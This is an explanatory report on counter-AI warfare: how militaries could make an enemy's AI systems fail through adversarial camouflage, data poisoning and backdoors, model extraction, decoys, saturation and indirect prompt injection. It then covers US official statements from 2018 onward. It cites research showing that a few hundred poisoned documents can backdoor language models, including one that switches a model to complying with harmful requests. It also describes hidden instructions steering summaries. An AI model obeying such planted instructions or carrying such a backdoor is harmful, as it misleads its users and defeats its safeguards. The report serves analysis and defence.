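# Counter-AI warfare in US, Chinese and Russian military thinking

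## What is counter-AI warfare, and what counts as evidence of it?

Counter-AI warfare is deliberate action to make an enemy's artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail, mislead their users or become unusable. Methods range from repainting a vehicle so that recognition software misses it, to slipping false examples into the software's training data, to cutting power to the computers that run it. Interest in such attacks has grown as militaries have adopted more AI systems. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US military used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the 2026 war with Iran, and how Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable decision-support systems, which are software that analyses information and suggests targets, assessments or plans to commanders.

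People use "counter-AI" in two senses. The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, by a former head of digital transformation at the CIA, uses it mainly for protecting one's own AI from manipulation. An essay in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, uses it for breaking an adversary's AI, and argues that Australia should put its effort into this rather than into building the best AI of its own. The definition of counter-AI warfare above covers the offensive sense. The matching defensive quality is robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly when conditions change or an opponent interferes.

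Fighting with AI is different from counter-AI warfare. A US Army corps was fighting with AI when it used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). An enemy that fed Maven false reports would be practising counter-AI warfare, whether or not it used AI itself.

Deception made with AI is counter-AI warfare only when it targets an AI system. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a US special operations leader's warning about the danger AI-enabled deception poses to future missions. A fabricated video meant to fool a general is a use of AI, but the same video becomes a counter-AI weapon if it is meant to fool the software that sorts the general's incoming footage. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*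 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, reports that writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, worry about both cases. It cites one article on fake signals, maps and videos built to deceive the PLA's AI, and another on AI-generated disinformation aimed at its commanders' judgment.

AI also fails without enemy interference. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and was prepared using AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026),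 CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and an analyst had misidentified the cargo. The incident is not counter-AI warfare because the reported cause is a mistake, although it could have served an enemy who wanted to provoke a clash between the United States and China.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that complex AI systems will have accidents in the normal course of things, which makes foreign interference hard to tell from malfunction. A wrong answer from a military AI is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Stronger evidence would show that an opponent acted against the system and that the act caused the error.

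### An imagined system, from training data to commander

Suppose an army flies a network of small drones along a front to find enemy artillery. Each drone carries a camera and a computer with recognition software. The drones send their detections by radio to a command post, where more software merges and ranks them and shows the ones most likely to be guns to a commander, who decides whether to fire. Parts of this already exist. Kunertova describes a Ukrainian practice in which one unit spots a target and shares it over an encrypted network, and whichever unit is free fires.

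The recognition software is a trained model, which is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, engineers collect thousands of images, and people give each one a label such as "howitzer", "truck" or "empty field". A training program runs an image through the calculation, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The engineers then keep the weights fixed and load the model onto the drones. There, the model gives each new image a score, such as 0.93 for "howitzer", and the drone sends an alert whenever the score passes a set threshold.

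No one writes down what a howitzer is. The weights reflect whatever separated the howitzer pictures from the rest, which may be the long barrel or, if most of the howitzer pictures came from a desert, just as easily the sand behind the gun. This shortcut does no harm while the drones fly over desert, and the engineers may never notice it, but the scores can collapse over snow. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, calls it almost a cliché that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. That applies both to the images that set the weights and to the images that the cameras deliver in use.

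**Training data** is thus the first link an enemy could attack. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute give an example in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In their example, an army that expects surveillance paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime. The other side trains a model on photographs of them, and the model learns to treat the star as the mark of an enemy vehicle. When war comes, the army removes the stars from its armour, and some appear on civilian cars. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell point out that the image collections are too large for analysts to check every image. An attacker also doesn't need to reach the battlefield. Shaza Arif, also writing in The Forge, lists the places where a military stores and labels its data among the possible targets.

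The next target is the **model** itself. An enemy who breaks into the supplier's network or picks up a crashed drone may obtain the weights. If the enemy can't get them, Starck and his co-authors suggest a slower method, which is to send out vehicles of different types, note which ones draw a reaction, and infer what the model classifies as a threat. Either way, the enemy can then rehearse attacks against its own copy. Someone with access during training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

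An attack on the **sensors** leaves the model untouched. The enemy can dazzle the cameras or change the guns' signature, which is the pattern of light, heat, radar return, sound or radio emission that a sensor or observer uses to recognise an object. The enemy can also set out decoys, which are false targets built to look real. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which the defending side used dummy guns this way. The software may work as designed and still identify a plywood decoy as a howitzer.

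An enemy can jam the **links** between drones and command post or send false messages over them, and can physically attack any satellite or cable that relays the traffic. The effect depends on the system's design. A drone that does its recognition on board can keep searching while jammed, but its detections reach the commander late or not at all, and artillery may have moved by the time a late report arrives.

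The **computer** on the drone must be light and run on a battery, so it has no spare capacity. The computers at the command post are more powerful, but they need electricity, cooling and shelter. An enemy can bomb them, cut their power, or swamp them with so many plausible false detections that the real guns appear far down the list.

The **human user** is last in the chain and sees icons and scores on a screen, not the actual guns. An enemy might steal the commander's password with a forged email, or manipulate the commander's trust in the software, since too much trust and too little both help the enemy. A commander who is short of time and approves whatever the software proposes will shell decoys. One who has shelled decoys all week may start to ignore the screen, which makes the system useless even though every part of it works. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that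 these tools can lead to misidentified targets even where a human formally remains in control.

### Data, algorithms, computing power and people

Analysts usually sort these targets into data, algorithms and computing power, which Kunertova calls the AI triad. In the artillery example, data means the training images and the live pictures from the cameras. Algorithms means the model, including its weights. Computing power means the processors and what they depend on, from chip factories to cooling water. PLA writers use the same three categories in their own scheme of attack. Sensors and links have no category of their own, and authors differ on where to put them. Kunertova counts blinding a sensor as an attack on data and cutting an undersea cable as an attack on computing power, though both stop information from arriving.

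The human user is a fourth kind of target, and perhaps the most exposed. Kunertova interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington, and the participants judged people the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. They had in mind personalised phishing, manipulation, cognitive bias and the loss of skills that people hand over to machines. The ranking is based on opinion, and nobody tested it on a working system. It fits the artillery example reasonably well, since every other attack in the chain succeeds only if the commander acts on the result or stops using the system.

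The same experts named the four most likely enemy actions: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms can handle, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Three of these would have made sense to a staff officer in 1980. Kunertova therefore argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability, only more serious consequences once commanders depend on it. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell partly agree. They find a precedent for false training data in the phantom army that the Allies used to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings, and they treat fooling a model in use as similar to camouflage. But they offer no precedent for reconstructing a model from its answers.

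Because so many of the methods are old, purpose has to distinguish counter-AI warfare from other kinds. Jamming a drone to make it crash is ordinary electronic warfare, but jamming drones so that the ranking software at the command post has incomplete data and puts the wrong guns first is counter-AI warfare. The transmitter may be the same in both cases, and an observer on the ground could not tell which effect the operator intended.

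### What a source can prove

Much of the public evidence on counter-AI warfare is military writing, which varies greatly in how much institutional backing it has.

Binding doctrine ranks highest as evidence. Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights, so a passage in it proves that the force has adopted an idea, but not that any unit has the equipment for it or has ever tried it. American joint doctrine, the guidance shared by all the services, is binding only in a qualified sense, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff have since 2019 described it as official advice that the commander's judgment can override.

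The next kind of evidence is official newspaper commentary, mainly from *PLA Daily*, which Wang and colleagues call the PLA's flagship official newspaper and a primary means of communicating with the whole force. An article there shows that an idea is acceptable to the leadership and that someone wants soldiers to think about it, but it is not an order. The contributors range from an air defence brigade to the PLA's National Defense University, so a single article is a poor guide to "the PLA's view". The RAND team adds that Chinese news media stay close to the Communist Party's positions and may leave out inconvenient weaknesses. An admitted weakness is therefore stronger evidence. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* described AI models altering facts to match their users' biases as a severe threat.

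Military journals publish the more detailed material. For example, *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026), in the American *Joint Force Quarterly*, argues that militaries should stop racing to deploy AI and instead seek "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems. One such article shows that its writers hold a view and that an editor found it worth printing, while a large number of them shows what a research community is working on.

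Articles in academic journals do not show what the PLA does. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals, and they caution that findings in academic journals might not represent actual PLA practice. They therefore compared the journals with news reports of AI in use. They found accounts from units in several regions of China that were using AI to manage logistics. They found conceptual discussion but no concrete applications of AI for speeding up combat decisions or getting machines to cooperate, two favourite subjects of the journals. They could read only the abstracts of some articles, and most articles were too recent for citation counts to show which ones mattered.

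The opinions of individual officers and analysts carry the least institutional weight. C4ISRNET's *Does the US Army need a strategy to counter AI?* records Lieutenant General Edward Cardon raising that question for an industry audience to think about. His remark shows that a senior officer was interested, but if anything it suggests that the Army had no such strategy. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* goes further and argues that the United States may lawfully corrupt the data behind enemy AI through covert action, even in peacetime, but this is one analyst's proposal.

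This order ranks sources by their authority, which does not make them correct. The red-star example comes from authors who state that their views are not the Army's, but official endorsement would not make it a better explanation of the mechanism. Only exercises, trials and combat can show that an attack works, and the reliability of any report on them still depends on who wrote it and what they could see.

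Secrecy limits the public evidence in all three countries. The full list of US joint doctrine publications can be viewed only by logging in with a military access card. Wang and colleagues suggest that in China, sensitive topics may appear only in classified or internal journals. Russia, like the other two, has reason to keep its methods secret, because a trick that fools an enemy's model works only until the enemy learns of it and retrains the model. Victims also have reason to keep quiet, because admitting a failure tells the attacker what worked. If any government had taken up the Lieber Institute proposal, the operation would by design have left no public trace. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles, acknowledges that it is difficult to establish how far either the American or the Chinese military has come with AI. Methods for defeating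 that AI are likely to be even better hidden.

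## How can an opponent make a military AI system fail?

Despite this secrecy, the principles behind most counter-AI methods are public, because civilian researchers have studied them for years. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks and terminology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. They sort attackers partly by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the model's weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker because that shows the worst an enemy could do. In war, an enemy would usually have to steal or capture something to learn that much.

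### Evasion

An evasion attack changes what a trained model sees so that it gives a wrong answer, without touching the model. In the classic version, which researchers developed on digital images, the attacker starts from a picture that the model labels correctly and searches for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

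Here $x$ is the original picture as a list of $n$ numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model is $f$, and $f(x)$ is the label it gives the picture, such as "howitzer". The attacker changes the picture by adding $\delta$ (delta), another list of $n$ numbers, to $x$ entry by entry. The size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in $\delta$. The symbol $\min_{\delta}$ means finding the $\delta$ that makes this size as small as possible while meeting the conditions after "subject to". The changed picture's label must not equal ($\neq$) the original label, and every number in the changed picture must stay between 0 and 1 ($\in [0,1]^n$) for it to be a valid picture. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$, say "truck", replaces the first condition with $f(x+\delta)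 = t$.

Small changes to a picture can fool a model because a picture contains so many numbers. A photograph with a million pixels has three million numbers. If the attacker shifts each one by an amount too small for a person to see, and every shift pushes the model's score the same way, the total effect can be large. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to shift each number. The Modern War Institute article cites the best-known example, in which researchers added faint colours to a photograph of a panda and the model labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

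An attacker without the model's weights has two options. One is to query the model repeatedly and adjust the picture after each answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The other is to train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and hope the same attack works on the real target.

An attacker on a battlefield can use paint, netting and printed panels but can't directly edit the image from an enemy's camera, so one pattern has to work from many heights and angles and in changing light. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measures how much that requirement weakens an attack on a segmentation model, which marks each pixel of an aerial image as vehicle or not. When a roof decal was fitted to a single simulated image, the model lost 47%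 of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. That loss fell to 6.5% when one decal had to serve every vehicle and view, and to 3% when the decal was also limited to what a real printer could produce, so such a decal hides little more than the area it covers.

Experiments on overhead detection have produced conflicting results about how much threat remains. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had full knowledge of a detector that finds cars in aerial photographs. When they pasted an optimised patch onto the car roofs in the images, the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 56.22% to 5.98%. With a random patch, it fell to 20.01%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but by this measure a random patch was enough to cause more than 70% of it. The pattern mattered more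 for the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the optimised patch and by 29% with the random one.

A force that chose its camouflage by simulation alone could pick the wrong design, as Woo and Lee's comparison of digital and real images shows. In the digital test, strips of pattern on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a patch on the roof did. With printed patterns and real cars, the roof patch worked better. In a street scene filmed from about 40 metres up, roof patches left 20% to 34% of the detector's normal confidence, and ground strips left 43% to 75%. Woo and Lee credit these physical figures to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues.

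Shrestha and colleagues are more sceptical. They compared each optimised decal with a plain control of the same size, and against four detectors the optimised version raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Against the segmentation model, it worked 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera no longer resolves much of the pattern. They also printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model cars. It never hid the car in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With so few photographs, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, and they warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

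Other tests from 2026 found much higher success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks (2026)* reports that patterned film on a 1:18 scale car defeated 66% to 73% of detection attempts, depending on the type of detection model. In *VFACamou (2026)*, a clothing pattern had success rates of 40% to 96% against eight person detectors. When the researchers printed it on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, it kept working as pose, angle and distance changed. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing (2026)* reports a 100% success rate, but from a small number of photographs of a 3D-printed car in front of a projected background.

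The results probably differ partly because the patterns covered different amounts of the target. Film over a whole car body or a full set of clothes gives the attacker far more surface than a roof decal. Some of the disagreement may also come from the lack of a control with an unpatterned covering, which is needed to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. None of these studies tested a military vehicle against a military system, so a commander could not treat any of the percentages as a forecast.

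Attackers outside the laboratory may not bother with optimised patterns. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, which found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had simply cropped, masked or blurred images, without calculating which changes would fool the detector. An army might similarly get most of the benefit of an optimised pattern by covering its equipment with mud and netting.

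A physical pattern keeps working until the enemy retrains the model on pictures of it or uses a different kind of sensor. A person who opened the original image would probably notice a strangely patterned roof, but a missed vehicle produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to open the image. Software that screens for such inputs is hard to build, because detecting them reliably is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

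### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning puts false or crafted examples into a model's training data. The red-star deception described earlier is an example that uses paint. Poisoning requires some influence over the training data but no access to the finished model, and often little knowledge beyond a good guess about what the other side will collect. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that this makes poisoning cheaper than a conventional cyber operation. The attacker doesn't need to break into a classified system if it is enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to gather it.

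Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer in only a few chosen cases, so overall accuracy hardly changes. A backdoor ties the wrong answer to a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model gave the new label to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. In the artillery example, the trigger could be an unusual netting pattern that the model has learned to associate with "truck".

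A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other kinds of poisoning, because the attacker has to influence the training data and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. In return, the attacker can choose when to activate it. Hershkovitz points out that the manipulation can stay dormant until a crisis, while the defender remains unsure whether the model has been compromised.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training data an attacker has to corrupt to backdoor a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights. It gave the larger models more text, as developers usually do. It then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned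 documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. These were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it met the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Including some variations in the amount of clean text, the team tested 24 combinations and trained three models for each, 72 in all.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same average length for this model, which would be hard to add unnoticed.

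The study gives strong reason to doubt that a large volume of training data protects a model. It is weaker evidence of what an enemy could do with a backdoor, because the main experiments made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. An enemy would rather have a system that quietly underrates one sector of the front. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with more directed behaviour, including a backdoor that switched a model from English to German and one that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. But they worked with language models, so 250 poisoned pictures would not necessarily do the same to a howitzer detector. They also assumed that the poisoned documents reach the training set, which may be the hardest part when a military collects its own data.

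The effect can last as long as anyone uses the weights, and may pass to models built from them. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German-language backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had introduced it. Other researchers have designed backdoors to survive later training. The victim may not notice a good backdoor until the trigger appears, because the model passes normal tests and an inspector cannot check its weights for hidden functions the way a programmer can check source code.

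Most documented cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory involve systems that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues list Google's spam filter, a service that classifies malicious software, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016. Frequent retraining on fresh footage is the obvious way for an army to respond to new camouflage, but it also gives the enemy regular opportunities to influence what the model learns.

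### Extraction of a model or its training data

Extraction means rebuilding a model from its outputs. It gives an enemy a copy on which to rehearse attacks, though it does not itself make the system fail. Recovering the exact original this way is impossible, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and even a copy that behaves identically can require an impractical amount of computation, but an attacker seldom needs a copy that accurate. Researchers with physical access to the hardware running a model have also recovered simple models from its electromagnetic emissions, so a captured drone is valuable even if its memory is encrypted.

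It is hard to predict how closely the copy must resemble the original. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate roof decal for each of two related segmentation models, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. The ConvNeXt-T decal raised the attack's success rate by 15.2 percentage points on ConvNeXt-T but by only 3.2 on Swin-T. The Swin-T decal raised it by 5.6 points on Swin-T and 6.0 on ConvNeXt-T. These are single runs, but they suggest that an enemy with an approximate copy could easily misjudge how well an attack will work.

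An opponent can also target the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the data used to train a model. The Modern War Institute article describes a hypothetical detector trained on secret photographs of a new enemy weapon. If the enemy can tell from the model's answers that those photographs were in the training set, it knows that the weapon is no longer secret. The attack requires only access to the model's inputs and outputs and a record to test.

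Replacing the model makes a stolen copy less useful, but the victim cannot make leaked training data secret again. The victim also has little chance of noticing the theft, because the model keeps working normally. A long series of odd queries might show up in a computer network's logs, but an opponent on a battlefield can query a drone's model by driving a truck past it, which looks like ordinary traffic.

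### Hostile instructions in text

Military staffs increasingly use language models to summarise reports and messages. These models process their operator's instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness indirect prompt injection, because the attacker needs no access to the system and relies on someone else to feed it the text.

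If the command post in the artillery example also used a language model to summarise intercepted messages and captured papers, an enemy who expected this could write instructions into documents likely to be intercepted or captured, telling the model to leave out a certain unit. Vassilev and colleagues report attacks on commercial systems with comparable effects. These attacks made models summarise sources incorrectly, suppress particular sources, stop using a search tool, or send a user's private data to the attacker. The hostile text can be in a part of the document that does not appear on screen. In one experiment, a single crafted document in a searchable collection was enough to steer the answers a model drew from that collection.

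The attacker needs a way to get text containing a hostile instruction in front of the model, but doesn't need access to its weights or much technical knowledge. Public posts and web pages are easy to plant, but a closed military network with vetted sources is much harder to reach. The effect usually ends when the model moves on to other material, but it lasts longer if the text stays in a collection the model consults repeatedly, or if the model can pass the instruction on in messages. The damage is greater when the model works as an agent, a program that can take actions with other software, because the instruction may then lead to an order or a deleted file instead of a bad paragraph.

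A summary with one unit missing reads as smoothly as a complete one. Readers may notice the omission if they compare the summary with the original, but the tool is meant to spare them from reading the originals.

### Decoys and altered signatures

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Major Brian Strom's thesis at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, argues that deception matters more against machines than against people. Soldiers fire at an enemy position partly to frighten the people in it into keeping their heads down. Autonomous weapons feel no fear, so fire affects them only if it damages them. An army that cannot destroy them all therefore has to deceive them.

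The simplest way is to change an object's signature. The Modern War Institute article suggests repainting tanks in woodland colours if the enemy's detector was trained on tanks in desert camouflage. This is evasion as defined above, but it requires no calculation. Repainting and decoys both require control over one's own equipment and some idea of which sensors the enemy uses, but no access to the enemy's model. The type of sensor matters because a wooden gun that looks real to an ordinary camera looks cold to a thermal one.

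A small calculation shows what decoys can do. Suppose a force has 12 guns and sets out 36 decoys, and the enemy's model flags 90% of the guns and 60% of the decoys. On average it reports 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 guns and 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 decoys. That makes 32.4 reported targets, of which one in three is real. In general,

$$\text{share of reported targets that are real} = \frac{pG}{pG + qD}$$

where $G$ is the number of guns, $D$ is the number of decoys, $p$ is the share of guns that the model flags and $q$ is the share of decoys that it flags. The figures are invented for illustration, and the formula assumes that the model reports each object once and raises no other false alarms.

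The decoys make each alert less likely to be a real gun. The model still finds 90% of the guns, so a test that counted only the guns it found would not reveal the problem. If the enemy has ammunition for 12 targets and picks them at random from the model's list, it will hit four guns on average. Without the decoys, it could have fired at every gun the model found, an average of 10.8.

The enemy can respond by requiring a higher score before the model raises an alert. If the model then flags only 70% of the guns and 30% of the decoys, the list contains 8.4 guns and 10.8 decoys. About 44% of the list is real, but the model now misses 3.6 guns instead of 1.2. A better model that still flagged 90% of the guns but only 20% of the decoys would help more, because 60% of the list would be real. The defender could push that back down to one in three by using 108 decoys instead of 36, so the outcome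 depends heavily on what a decoy costs compared with a shell and with a better model.

A decoy works until someone destroys it or looks closely enough to recognise it, and a repainted vehicle works until the enemy updates its AI model. The enemy may suspect deception when two types of sensor disagree or when the totals are implausible. A count of 32 guns in a unit that should have 12 strongly suggests decoys, but the enemy still wouldn't know which 12 are real.

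### Saturation of links and computers

Decoys also add to the workload. In the example they triple the number of reports that the command post has to handle, and an opponent can use overload as an attack in its own right. If a computer can process 100 detections a minute and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 detections are waiting and each new one waits six minutes to be processed. A gun that moves every five minutes will have left its position by then, even if the software identified it correctly.

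An attacker can overload a system without knowing anything about the model. Kunertova warns that flooding a decision-support system with noisy data could deepen a commander's confusion. Jamming has a similar result because it reduces the capacity of the communications link. Vassilev and colleagues describe a subtler method, the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker crafts inputs that take a model unusually long to process, wasting time and electricity. The attacker only needs to be able to send inputs. On a small drone, this attack would drain the battery that keeps it flying. An attacker can similarly slow a language model with text that instructs it to finish a long task before answering.

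The most violent method is to destroy the hardware. Kunertova's study considered a nuclear explosion set off for its electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics over a wide area. Experts at the project's workshop considered this highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO, even to stop a mass drone attack.

The effects of saturation usually end soon after the attacker stops, once the system clears its backlog, whereas destroyed equipment stays out of action until someone replaces it. Saturation is also the easiest attack to notice, because screens freeze and reports arrive late, though a surge of ordinary data can cause the same problems.

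### Are these vulnerabilities new?

Much of the evidence above supports Kunertova's view that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability. Decoys and jamming are older than computers, a poisoned data set is much like a forged document, and a stolen model is much like a stolen codebook. But she thinks the speed, opacity and physical infrastructure of AI systems leave more room for error and miscalculation.

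Vassilev and colleagues, writing about the technology in general, argue instead that machine-learning systems can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot, because they are statistical and depend on data. On the battlefield, the case that the problem is new rests largely on scale, confidence and speed.

Identical copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a decoy has a 60% chance of fooling any one human observer. If ten observers judge it independently, the chance that it fools all of them is about 0.6%. If ten drones run the same model and see the decoy from similar positions, the chance stays close to 60%, because they will nearly always reach the same judgment. Real observers are not fully independent, since they train from the same manuals and talk to each other, and copies of ordinary software have always shared bugs. But a programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines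 of code, while a flaw in a model can't be traced to a few lines and can remain after the next round of training.

Models, like people, can be confident when they are wrong, as with the panda. But an officer can ask a hesitant scout how sure he is and why, whereas ranking software only sorts by the score. Overconfidence is more of a problem with false targets than with hidden ones. When Shrestha and colleagues' decals made a detector miss a vehicle, its confidence had typically dropped from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the alert threshold, so the user did not see that the detector was uncertain.

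Speed makes people less likely to catch the system's errors. With a smaller targeting staff, fewer people look at each image before someone acts on it. Kunertova makes a similar point about compressed timelines, but treats it as a problem of human judgment rather than a new weakness of the machine.

Part of this dispute is about the word "kind". Kunertova's case is strong if the word refers to what an attacker targets, because data, software and hardware were all targets before AI. It is weaker if the word refers to what an attacker has to do, because reconstructing a model from its answers or planting a behaviour that waits for a trigger in the landscape has no close precedent in deceiving people. The practical disagreement is about protection. In Kunertova's most favourable scenario, good cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply keep the risks of military AI manageable. Those measures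 help against stolen weights and tampered data. They do nothing against a painted roof, a wooden gun or a misleading sentence in a captured document, because the enemy doesn't need to break in when the system receives the deceptive input through the channel its designers intended.

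## What has the United States said about attacking enemy AI?

American officials have talked openly about attacking enemy AI since at least 2019, but most publicly available official guidance is about protecting American systems. The detailed proposals for attack come from individuals writing in their own names. None of these writers shows that the United States has done what they propose, and all of them have trouble explaining how an attacker would know whether the attack had worked.

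### Early statements, 2018 to 2022

According to Inside Defense, Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, signed a memo in June 2018 ordering a study of "counter autonomy". He asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, to assess the threat to US forces, the gaps in American capabilities and the new weapons that might be needed.

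While the board was still at work, other officials sounded confident. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports on a special operations conference held that February. Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency said there that autonomy appeared to be an Achilles' heel for both sides, and was as much an opportunity as a vulnerability. He expected rivals to gain an early advantage by accepting more risk than the United States would, and then to struggle because they give junior leaders too little freedom to make decisions. Mike Kramer, who headed technology and strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization, told the conference, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." Kramer described no programme or attack, though his use of the present tense makes it sound as if operations were already under way.

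A third speaker, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that such attacks would work because an AI system depends on layers of data, computing power, learned models and planning software, and disturbing any one layer makes the rest fail. He also said that a modern fighter engine has about 5,000 sensors, each a possible entry point for false data. That probably overstates the danger, since a system with 5,000 sensors can also compare them and ignore one whose readings don't match those of its neighbours. The article's main demonstration is an experiment in which strips of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

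Wager also said that a machine is easier to defeat than a human. Strom took nearly the opposite view in his 2021 thesis, citing a simulated dogfighting contest in which an AI program beat a human pilot five times out of five. Both could be right, because a program that wins every fight resembling its training can still be beaten by a trick its training didn't cover. Strom complained that the Pentagon was not studying such tricks. Its research agency explored what AI could do and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center concentrated on delivering AI quickly, but neither looked closely at combat between two forces that both had AI. He urged investment in ways to deceive machine learning while AI still performed worse than people in war.

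The Defense Science Board (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion. It defined counter autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission, including destroying it, confusing its sensors, poisoning its data and making its operator lose trust in it. This is broader than counter-AI warfare because it includes autonomous systems that use little AI. Even with this broad definition, the board's task force struggled to find American programmes on the subject. The main exception was defence against drones, which the task force considered important but too narrow.

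The board urged the United States to protect its own systems and "discover and prepare to exploit vulnerabilities and brittleness in adversary systems". It recommended a senior official for counter autonomy, independent of the official in charge of autonomy and equal in rank. It also proposed a single Pentagon-wide community for autonomy and counter autonomy, modelled on the existing one for stealth and stealth detection. It called for an opposing force to imitate enemy autonomy in exercises, specialist teams to attack it, and new tactics. The board withheld its recommendation on intelligence as sensitive, a major omission from the public version because an attacker needs to know what the enemy's system is designed to detect and what data it was trained on. The board only gives advice, and it notes that its report does not necessarily represent the Pentagon's position.

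The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI, considered how to defend American AI against attack in its final report, published in March 2021. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a summary of the report's first chapter, lists "adversarial AI" among five threats to the United States. It warns that engineers had mostly treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought, and it cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The commission recommended creating a national framework for assessing such threats and forming red teams of specialists who would try to break the government's own models.

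NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the summary of a later chapter, predicts that military advantage will depend on data, algorithms, networks, weapons and the concepts for using them. It recommends adopting AI faster and making it work with allies' systems. It does not recommend attacking the enemy's data, algorithms and networks, though that would follow from its prediction. By then, American specialists were using "AI assurance" for the science of protecting AI and "counter-AI" for the science of attacking it.

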